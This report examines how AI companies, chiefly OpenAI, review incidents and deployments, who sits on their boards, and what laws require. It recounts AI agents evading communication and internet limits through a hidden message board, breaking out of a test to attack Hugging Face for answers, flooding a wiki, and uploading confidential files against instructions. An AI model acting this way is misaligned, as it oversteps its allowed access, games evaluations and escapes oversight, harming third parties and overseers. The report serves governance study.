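# How AI companies' incident and deployment review boards are composed, how they decide, and whom they represent

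## What AI incident and deployment review boards are

An AI review board is a group of people who examine a company's AI models after something goes wrong or before a model goes into use. In an incident review, the board tries to establish what caused the incident and what must change. In a deployment review, it considers whether a model may be released to customers or to the company's own staff, and on what conditions. Some boards make the final decision, while others only make a recommendation to a manager, who decides.

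Few AI companies use the name "incident review board." Response teams, safety groups, executives and committees of directors share the work, under titles that vary by company. In this report, "review board" therefore means any standing group that reviews incidents or deployments. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides this work among the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of safety leaders; the executives whom the SAG advises; and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board of directors.

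### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, could have caused it, or acted outside the limits that people had set for it. This definition is broader than some, such as the one in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which covers events that did harm and near misses, events that could have done harm but did not. A hazard is a condition in a system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, tends to copy files to public websites. That tendency is a hazard. If the agent copies a confidential file but nobody opens it, the event is a near miss. If a stranger opens the file and exploits its contents, the event has done harm. Wei and Heim do not insist that others use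 their wording, and they note that no agreed definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025.

The clause about limits is meant for cases like the one OpenAI confirmed in 2026, in which AI agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, requires signatories to report serious security breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the incident fitted none of these categories cleanly. It was misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended, without a breach or any measurable harm.

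Many near misses also fall below the threshold at which a company must notify a government, and are generally better suited to voluntary sharing between companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers. If so, the company's own review may be the only close examination a near miss gets.

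### Review before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. Internal deployment is a separate stage because employees are by then using the model for practical work.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes what such a review involves. Staff first test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, for instance in cyberattacks or biological weapons. They then estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff explain why in writing and list the foreseeable conditions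 under which their reasoning would no longer hold. The SAG's recommendations inform this written explanation.

The SAG's power is advisory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the SAG recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. It is less clear how often the SAG takes part, because OpenAI wrote in November 2026 only that it "may" review its determinations with the group. A model could therefore advance without the SAG's review. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way.

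A review just before release can come too late. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still evaluating broke out of a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This would move the first review into training, though OpenAI calls the guidelines early and expects them to evolve.

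### Response, review and audit

Incident response means limiting the damage and recovering while an incident is still unfolding. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as real-time work under pressure and uncertainty. The developer's technical, legal and security teams lead it, sometimes with outside lawyers or forensic consultants. Review is slower and examines why the incident happened and whether it will happen again.

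The same people may both contain the damage from an incident and find its root cause, as OpenAI's response teams do. This is a sensible way to save effort because they know the case best, but it also means that the first account of the causes comes from people with a stake in how the response went.

Internal audit is further removed from the event. Auditors check that a company's procedures exist, work and are in use, and they report directly to the board of directors. If an agent leaks a file, a reviewer asks why it did so, while an auditor asks whether staff followed the company's procedure for leaks and whether that procedure is any good. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists incident response among the areas auditors could examine, along with safety committees and the checks that a model must pass before release.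 Auditors could therefore examine the review boards themselves. Internal audit is routine in banks and listed companies, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in December 2025 that anyone was doing it for the governance of AI developers. Outside checks dealt mostly with narrower technical matters, such as whether a model can help with cyberattacks.

### One incident from detection to disclosure

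For a long time, outsiders had little information about how AI companies handle incidents. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Some developers answered its survey. OpenAI described response leads and on-call rotas. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one live drill in the previous year.

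OpenAI has since outlined its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in enough detail to follow a case through. In this invented example, a medical clinic uses an AI company's bookkeeping agent to reconcile a month of invoices, and tells it to work only with files on the clinic's own computers. The agent splits the job with a second agent, finds no approved way to pass on the spreadsheet, and puts it on a public file-hosting site, where four hundred patients' names remain for nine hours. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports a similar real incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files.

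A bookkeeper at the clinic spots the link in the agent's log and writes to the company's support desk. Under OpenAI's plan, the company detects incidents through customer complaints, automated monitoring, employee reports, and word from regulators or the press. Sometimes the victim notices first, as when Hugging Face reported its break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reconstruction in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, OpenAI worked out what had happened a week or more after the models got in.

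The next step is triage, in which someone on duty decides whether the complaint describes an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. This person has considerable power, because a complaint filed as an ordinary software bug may go no further. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), published in August, describes a stricter OpenAI rule for alerts from the automated monitoring of the company's own training runs and tests. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, which is hardly enough time for a committee to meet, and should pause the activity if they cannot.

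Meanwhile, the response team removes the clinic's file and switches off uploads for every customer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can restrict functions in this way or roll a model back worldwide, as it did after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

Under OpenAI's plan, investigators determine an incident's root cause, scope and impact. At the invented company, engineers learn that training had rewarded the agent for finishing jobs, and that no test had covered two agents sharing a file. The logs show the same behaviour at eleven other customers. Outsiders may join the investigation in more serious cases. OpenAI said in July that it was reviewing the Hugging Face attack with external advisors and under the oversight of the SSC. It published its findings the next month in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities,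 issued its own report with Redwood Research, another safety group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found METR's account far more revealing, partly because OpenAI's quoted almost none of the models' reasoning.

Then somebody has to choose what to change. The head of product wants uploads back within a week, with a warning to customers. The head of safety wants them off until a retrained agent has passed new tests. OpenAI says it will put longer-term fixes in place after the investigation, but it doesn't name a person or committee to choose them. Its rules for releases are more definite, and they may cover part of the dispute, because OpenAI lists the release of an updated model as a possible occasion for a new evaluation. It also includes incident investigations in the evidence for its risk assessments, so an incident review that settles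 little at the time may still affect a deployment review months later.

If the head of safety wins, engineers retrain the agent, add a monitor for uploads and build an approved way for agents to share files. The work would naturally end with a written account of the lessons, the step that most resembles an air-crash report. That step is optional in OpenAI's plan, under which the company may hold a retrospective "if needed".

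Companies may disclose incidents to the authorities and to the public. Lawyers check whether any statute requires a report to the authorities, and by when. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) covers public disclosure. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review and sort into one of three tracks. According to Fried and Sabin, the timetable is six business days for a case that is ready to publish, 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases, which generally involve third parties. If colleagues overrule an employee who wants an incident published, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership. The Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The clinic's case probably would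 too. Earlier disclosures could take even longer. Two of the file uploads that OpenAI disclosed that September had happened the previous October and in January.

Privacy law may require someone to tell the patients. Under its plan, OpenAI only has to consider whether outreach beyond its legal obligations and voluntary commitments is "advisable".

### How the bodies differ

Review bodies differ in where they sit, when they act, how much power they have and how long they last. A panel formed for one case does the same work as a board, though it is not strictly one because it dissolves afterwards.

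| Difference | One class | The other class |
|---|---|---|
| Internal or external | Internal: OpenAI's SAG | External: METR, Redwood Research |
| Before or after the event | Before: the SAG, on deployment | After: METR and Redwood Research, on the Hugging Face attack |
| Advisory or binding | Advisory: the SAG | Binding: OpenAI's leadership, which approves or rejects the SAG's recommendations |
| Standing or convened for one case | Standing: the SAG, the SSC | One case: the METR and Redwood Research investigation |

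Some bodies fit more than one category. The SSC oversees deployment decisions and also oversaw the review of the Hugging Face attack. METR investigated that attack as a single case, then took on a longer-running role in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess OpenAI's safety work as outside organisations. Researchers who spoke to the American broadcaster NPR think the four have narrower access than OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report on Boise State Public Radio's site, 2026).

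The boards that make binding decisions are made up of the company's own managers. Advisory bodies can still have influence. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has no regulatory authority, and Wei and Heim count this among the reasons companies are willing to work with it.

A body's place in the table is a poor guide to how well it would have handled the clinic's spreadsheet. That depends on who passed the bookkeeper's complaint upward and who could have left it in the support queue. It also depends on who took part when product and safety disagreed, and which of them made the final decision. Other factors are who could see the agent's logs, including whether anyone outside the company could, and whether anyone represented the four hundred patients with an interest in the outcome. Finally, it matters whether the reviewers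 tested the engineers' explanation of what the agent did or accepted it because it came from engineers.

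## Which cases reach a board

A review board cannot stop a release that nobody tells it about, or learn from an incident that an engineer has filed as a software bug. Referral, or putting a case before a board, is therefore a form of power. The people who hold it may be junior, like whoever opened the bookkeeper's complaint at the support desk, or senior, like a chief executive who decides that a model needs no review.

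Failures to refer cases to a board are harder to study than a board's bad decisions. A board that approves a dangerous model will probably leave minutes or a recommendation, but it will have no record of a case that nobody referred. Most of the public evidence on unreferred cases therefore comes from lawsuits, leaks and incidents too large to hide.

### Four routes to review

Cases reach reviewers most reliably when a rule sends them automatically, because nobody has to decide whether they deserve review. OpenAI, for example, requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage of its lifecycle to the next. Software can also flag cases, for instance by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

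Automatic triggers cover only the activities that someone thought to monitor. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI ran automatic monitors on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. The company later estimated that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had already improved the system using what it learned from the attack. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

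Where no rule applies, whether a case reaches the board depends largely on the team that trained, tested or launched the model. That team is well placed to spot problems because it sees the logs first and knows what normal behaviour looks like. But it also has a launch date to meet and its own mistakes to explain, which can discourage it from referring cases. Even a scrupulous team may get so used to a model's oddities that it stops reporting them.

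Some companies let any employee go around that team. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out how staff can report misconduct and other concerns. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, notes that the policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as breaches of the Preparedness Framework and gaps in red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses). The company promises to acknowledge a concern within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It also checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

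Under that policy, subject matter experts and senior leaders review the concern, and "potentially" the SSC does too. An employee can therefore start the process but cannot count on the case reaching the directors. AIWI also found it unclear whether the experts come from inside or outside the company. Thirty days is a long time to wait for an update, given that in July a group of agents took two days to go from finding a third party's passwords to moving through its servers.

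Outsiders are usually the last to notice a problem, because they cannot see a company's logs and tend to learn of it only once it affects them. Their complaints go to a support desk, a security contact or a journalist, and someone at the company must still decide whether to tell a review board. But outsiders are not bound by the company's launch dates or chain of command. In 2026 they were the first to make public both of OpenAI's best-known incidents.

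### The deployment safety board

OpenAI once had a joint deployment safety board with Microsoft, its investor and commercial partner, to review models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of Bing in India, although the board had not approved the model. According to a letter that Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft at first denied the test. It reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle and the press took an interest.

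Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of his brief dismissal in 2023. That winter, he told them that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

In 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the India test in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the test among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

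The safety board had no chance to debate giving users in India access to the model. Two companies ran the board, and one of them could evidently give users access to a model without waiting for the board's approval. The directors, who might have objected, relied on the chief executive to tell them what the board had approved.

In a video deposition shown in court on May 6, 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department saw no need for the deployment safety board to review a later model. Asked whether that was true, she said "no" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*; Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She had confirmed that Jason Kwon, then the head of the legal department, was giving a different account. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly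 Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing The New Yorker.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that GPT-4 Turbo was released without review, but he put this to an expert witness, David Schizer, as a fact to assume, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion about good governance, and his role did not extend to establishing the facts. Murati's reported testimony is narrower than Molo's claim because it concerns what Altman said, and a false statement that the model was exempt would not prove that nobody reviewed it in the end.

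The witnesses also had their own interests. Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, so it is hard to dismiss her as a longtime opponent of his.

Even on the most charitable reading, one executive's account of what the lawyers had said might have been enough to exempt a model from review. Murati found the discrepancy because she asked. A rule requiring every exemption to be in writing, with a copy to the safety board, would have made it much harder to exempt a model wrongly, whether by accident or on purpose.

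The directors had a similar complaint about ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that they "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication". Her testimony doesn't show whether the deployment safety board saw ChatGPT. She is also not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.

### From the first signs to the Hugging Face attack

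A referral can fail even when nobody misleads anyone. Before the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to a test, they had got around limits on their communication and internet access. Some people at OpenAI had seen the early signs about six weeks before the break-in.

According to OpenAI's chronology, agents began leaving notes for one another on May 12 in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. OpenAI discovered this on May 25, according to Financial Express's account of the company's later disclosures. An agent reached the open internet the next day. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access, but the evaluations went ahead.

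There may have been earlier signs. Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had targeted two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had started to find Hugging Face credentials by late May, although OpenAI believes this was unrelated to the later breach.

On July 4 the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The incident was the best chance to connect the two sets of facts, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt Artifactory, which incidentally erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and by July 8 the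 agents had a new message board.

The agents began using Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and were inside the company's systems the next day. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 19 an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and staff began to stop the evaluations. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21, eight weeks after its team had noticed the first signs.

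Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, stresses that the company recognised its own models only after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI gives more credit to its alert of July 19. Both accounts can be true, because the alert exposed what the agents were doing, and Hugging Face's announcement three days earlier probably made it easier to work out where they had been.

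OpenAI concedes part of the failure. It wrote in its summary of the incident that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, though Metz and Stone quote a softer "could have" from its full report.

The problem is easier to recognise in hindsight. A company that runs huge numbers of agents must see a great deal of odd behaviour, and a note asking whether anyone has a missing file does not look much like the start of a break-in. If staff sent every such note to a review board, the board would have more cases than it could handle. But internet access from an environment that is supposed to have none is rare and clear enough to trigger a review automatically, and in this case that rule would have brought in reviewers in May.

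The decision to resume the evaluations also warranted review, because it returned the same models to much the same conditions with reduced safeguards. Yet no review board appears in OpenAI's published chronology before the July 21 disclosure. Since then, the company has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. If staff follow these rules, it will at least be clear who approved a restart.

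Outsiders have since opened reviews that OpenAI cannot decline. By early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states were looking into the incident, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). On November 16, California sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The allegation is still untested, but what the internal team saw in May, and whom it told, will presumably be important in deciding whether the attack was foreseeable.

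Nguyen and colleagues warn that talk of "rogue" agents could undermine these inquiries by drawing attention away from the managers who designed the conditions. The same risk exists inside a company, where the description of a case helps determine who reviews it. Alignment researchers are the right people to explain why a model searched for answers on someone else's servers, but it is less clear that they should judge whether their own managers should have restarted the test.

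### The wiki incident and the three tracks

The importance of labels became clearer on September 4, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki. (The Next Web put the number at 18,000.) The German wiki for software developers had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

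According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders learned of the wiki posts weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it regarded the wiki posts as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, had gone through the usual procedure for security incidents.

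Two similar events took different routes because staff classified them differently. A security incident brings in responders and lawyers and starts a search for victims to notify, while a research finding can wait for the next paper. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its disclosures had been "ad hoc". The company had often waited until it had several cases to publish together, or had put them in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes a post in which OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

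OpenAI's September 16 reporting framework lets any employee flag a suspected case. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether the model affected anyone outside the company.

Two of the framework's three tracks have deadlines of six and 12 business days. The third, for larger investigations, has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. That track is meant particularly for incidents involving third parties, so the cases in which outsiders have the most at stake have no deadline. OpenAI may still notify the people affected before it publishes anything.

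The framework gives more people the right to raise a case, but specialists at the company still decide what happens to it. If the framework had existed in the summer, an employee could have flagged the wiki posts, but the report might well have gone to people who already thought them unremarkable. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

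Disclosure is also separate from review, so a case can appear on OpenAI's website within six days without the SAG or the SSC deciding that anything must change. Publication is still valuable because it lets outsiders press for a review that insiders did not think necessary. It therefore helps that the company has committed to publishing cases before it has fully fixed the behaviour.

The first six reports show how slow the old practice was. Dates in Financial Express imply that OpenAI disclosed the incidents between five weeks and five months after discovering them. Faster publication would only partly have helped with the file upload of October 2025, because OpenAI did not discover it until the following May and could not have referred it for review before then. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI attributed the six incidents to weak security controls and to models that had advanced faster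 than it expected. OpenAI also cautioned that these were individual cases and did not show how often its models misbehave.

### What the law makes companies report

A legal duty to report makes it riskier to leave an incident in a support queue. Someone has to decide before a deadline whether the event meets the legal definition. These are the main deadlines in the American state laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

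| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

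The California law has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

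New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

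Most of the incidents described so far would probably fall outside the American laws. Nobody died or was physically injured because of the wiki posts, the file uploads or the Hugging Face attack. A lawyer might argue that the agents in the Hugging Face case deceived their developer, but would also have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wants legislators to expand them because voluntary disclosure is limited.

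The European rules cover more cases. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act, and note that OpenAI informed the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The wiki incident, which does not fit the EU code's categories, seems to fall outside all four sets of rules. Reportable cases do not necessarily become public, because the reports go to the AI Office and national authorities.

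The European deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the event, so slow referral is a legal problem as well as a practical one. If an engineer knows about a breach for three weeks before telling the incident team, the company may have to argue about whose awareness counts.

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, fears that stricter duties could bring fewer cases to light. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), he says companies may hide what they find if a report automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, in which a manufacturer sometimes knows of a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. The worry is reasonable, but it applies mainly to harsh penalties for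 the incident itself. A law can be lenient with companies that report promptly and still punish those that conceal incidents.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. The company must update the reporting employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is the closest these laws come to compulsory referral, but it applies only to catastrophic risks, and a quarter is longer than the time from the first message between OpenAI's agents to the July 21 disclosure.

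The statute does not require the directors who receive those reports to have any particular expertise or independence. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, and the EU code requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, but both let the company decide who sits on any review board. The New York and Illinois laws, as The Paypers and Morrison Foerster describe them, also contain no rule on membership.

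## Who sits on the boards and who appoints them

The law leaves membership open, so it depends mostly on company policy. A company could fill its review board with people who report to the executive launching the model and still comply. OpenAI is a partial exception. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments from it, including several about the people who oversee safety.

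### Four tests of independence

A review board is independent to the extent that the people under review do not control it. This depends on who appoints the reviewers, who pays them, who controls the information they receive, and who can remove them.

An executive who appoints reviewers can choose people who are likely to agree. The executive may do this in good faith, since colleagues who share one's views tend to seem sensible. Pay includes shares as well as salary, so an employee on the board has a reason to approve a launch that would raise the value of their shares. A board without the budget to hire its own analyst has to rely on the company's. The power to remove a reviewer matters most when that reviewer is about to oppose the person who holds it.

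Information is the easiest of the four to overlook. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman, but they relied on him to tell them what the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved.

### The first AI ethics boards

Much of the debate about composition goes back to *How to design an AI ethics board* by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023). They define an ethics board as any collective body meant to promote ethical behaviour in a company, and they consider overseeing model releases as one of its possible jobs. They wrote the paper after two prominent failures. Google closed an eight-member external council a week after announcing it, partly because two of the appointments had prompted staff petitions. Nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, left in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

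Google's experience suggests that a mistake in the first appointments may end a board. Schuett and colleagues would often have a formation committee with the time and expertise to vet candidates appoint the first members. The board would then choose its own later members, so that the company could not gradually change the board's direction. Meta set up its Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, in roughly this way. A formation committee appointed the first members, and a committee of the board now selects new ones, whom the public can also suggest. However, a board that chooses its own members may become insular, and outsiders cannot easily correct a bad choice.

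Schuett and colleagues would allow board members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. They would not allow members to be removed for the substance of their decisions.

Most boards will probably need technical, ethical and legal expertise. Senior members get more attention from executives, which matters a great deal when a board can only advise, but junior members often do the actual work. A company may want celebrity members mainly for publicity. Most of the boards examined had between 10 and 20 members. Smaller boards can discuss a case and agree more easily, but one member's conflict of interest has more influence on the result.

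Time and money also limit what a board can do. Axon's board held two official meetings a year, and members received about $15,000 annually ($5,000 plus $5,000 per meeting) and travel expenses. Members of Meta's board work part-time for a reported six-figure salary. None of the external boards in the study seemed to require full-time work. A part-time board can question a particular risk assessment, but it will struggle to judge how well a company manages risk from day to day, because that requires getting to know its staff and habits over a long period.

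Meta tried to make the board's members more independent by paying them indirectly. It funds a trust, which funds a limited liability company, which contracts with the members. However, Meta appoints the trustees. The arrangement probably protects an individual member who annoys the company better than it protects the board as a whole.

Other developers kept their committees closer to management. In 2023 DeepMind had an Institutional Review Committee, which oversaw its human rights policy and had played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. Its members seemed to be employees who served alongside their main jobs. Microsoft's 20-member AETHER committee advised the company's leaders and regularly invited engineers to its working groups. Neither committee is much of a precedent for independent deployment review. Meta's Oversight Board is more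 independent, but it isn't much of a precedent either because it reviews posts rather than models.

Companies have since written much more about their safety procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used 65 criteria to assess the frameworks that 12 companies had published since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and risk governance was one of the four areas it covered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for both internal and external oversight among the features that many of these policies share. Such a plan can leave out who does the overseeing, so a company could meet its commitment to internal oversight with a board made up entirely of the chief executive's deputies.

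Schuett and colleagues noted that many company directors work part-time and depend on management for information, so they need an ally inside the company. Internal auditors of the kind that Gomez, Buick and colleagues later proposed could fill that role. They would know the company from daily work but answer to its directors, which would make them somewhat less beholden to its managers, although the company would still pay them.

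### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of company leaders from different parts of OpenAI. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and management may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so when members disagree, one management appointee can decide the group's recommendation to management.

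OpenAI says the short terms are meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives, which is a reasonable aim. But they also let the executives whose launches the group assesses decide each year whether members keep their places. Management can replace a difficult member by waiting until the term ends and appointing someone else. A longer, non-renewable term would give members less reason to worry about how management will react to an unwelcome recommendation.

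The SAG gets its information mainly from the company's own staff, who write the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. It may ask independent experts for an opinion on this evidence but does not have to. Employees outside the group may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive material. This is a useful check because a researcher who ran the tests could notice that the group had misread the results.

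The evidence the SAG receives may have changed. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Other staff may well have taken over the team's work, but the SAG depends on the knowledge of whoever writes its reports.

The SAG therefore fails all four tests. Its job is to advise management, and executives usually choose their own advisers, so this is not the serious fault it would be in a body meant to check management. OpenAI's design assigns independent oversight to the SSC.

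### The Safety and Security Committee

The SSC was not very independent at first either. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May, one of the four directors leading it was Altman, the executive responsible for the safety decisions it was to examine. The others were Bret Taylor, the chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

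Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, who directed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was no longer a member. Fortune (2024) listed the other members as D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

Paul Christiano joined the SSC on September 9, 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. If nobody from the 2024 committee has left, the SSC now has five members, two of whom, Christiano and Kolter, are machine learning researchers.

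Christiano seems unlikely to approve decisions without scrutiny. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. The OpenAI Foundation said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

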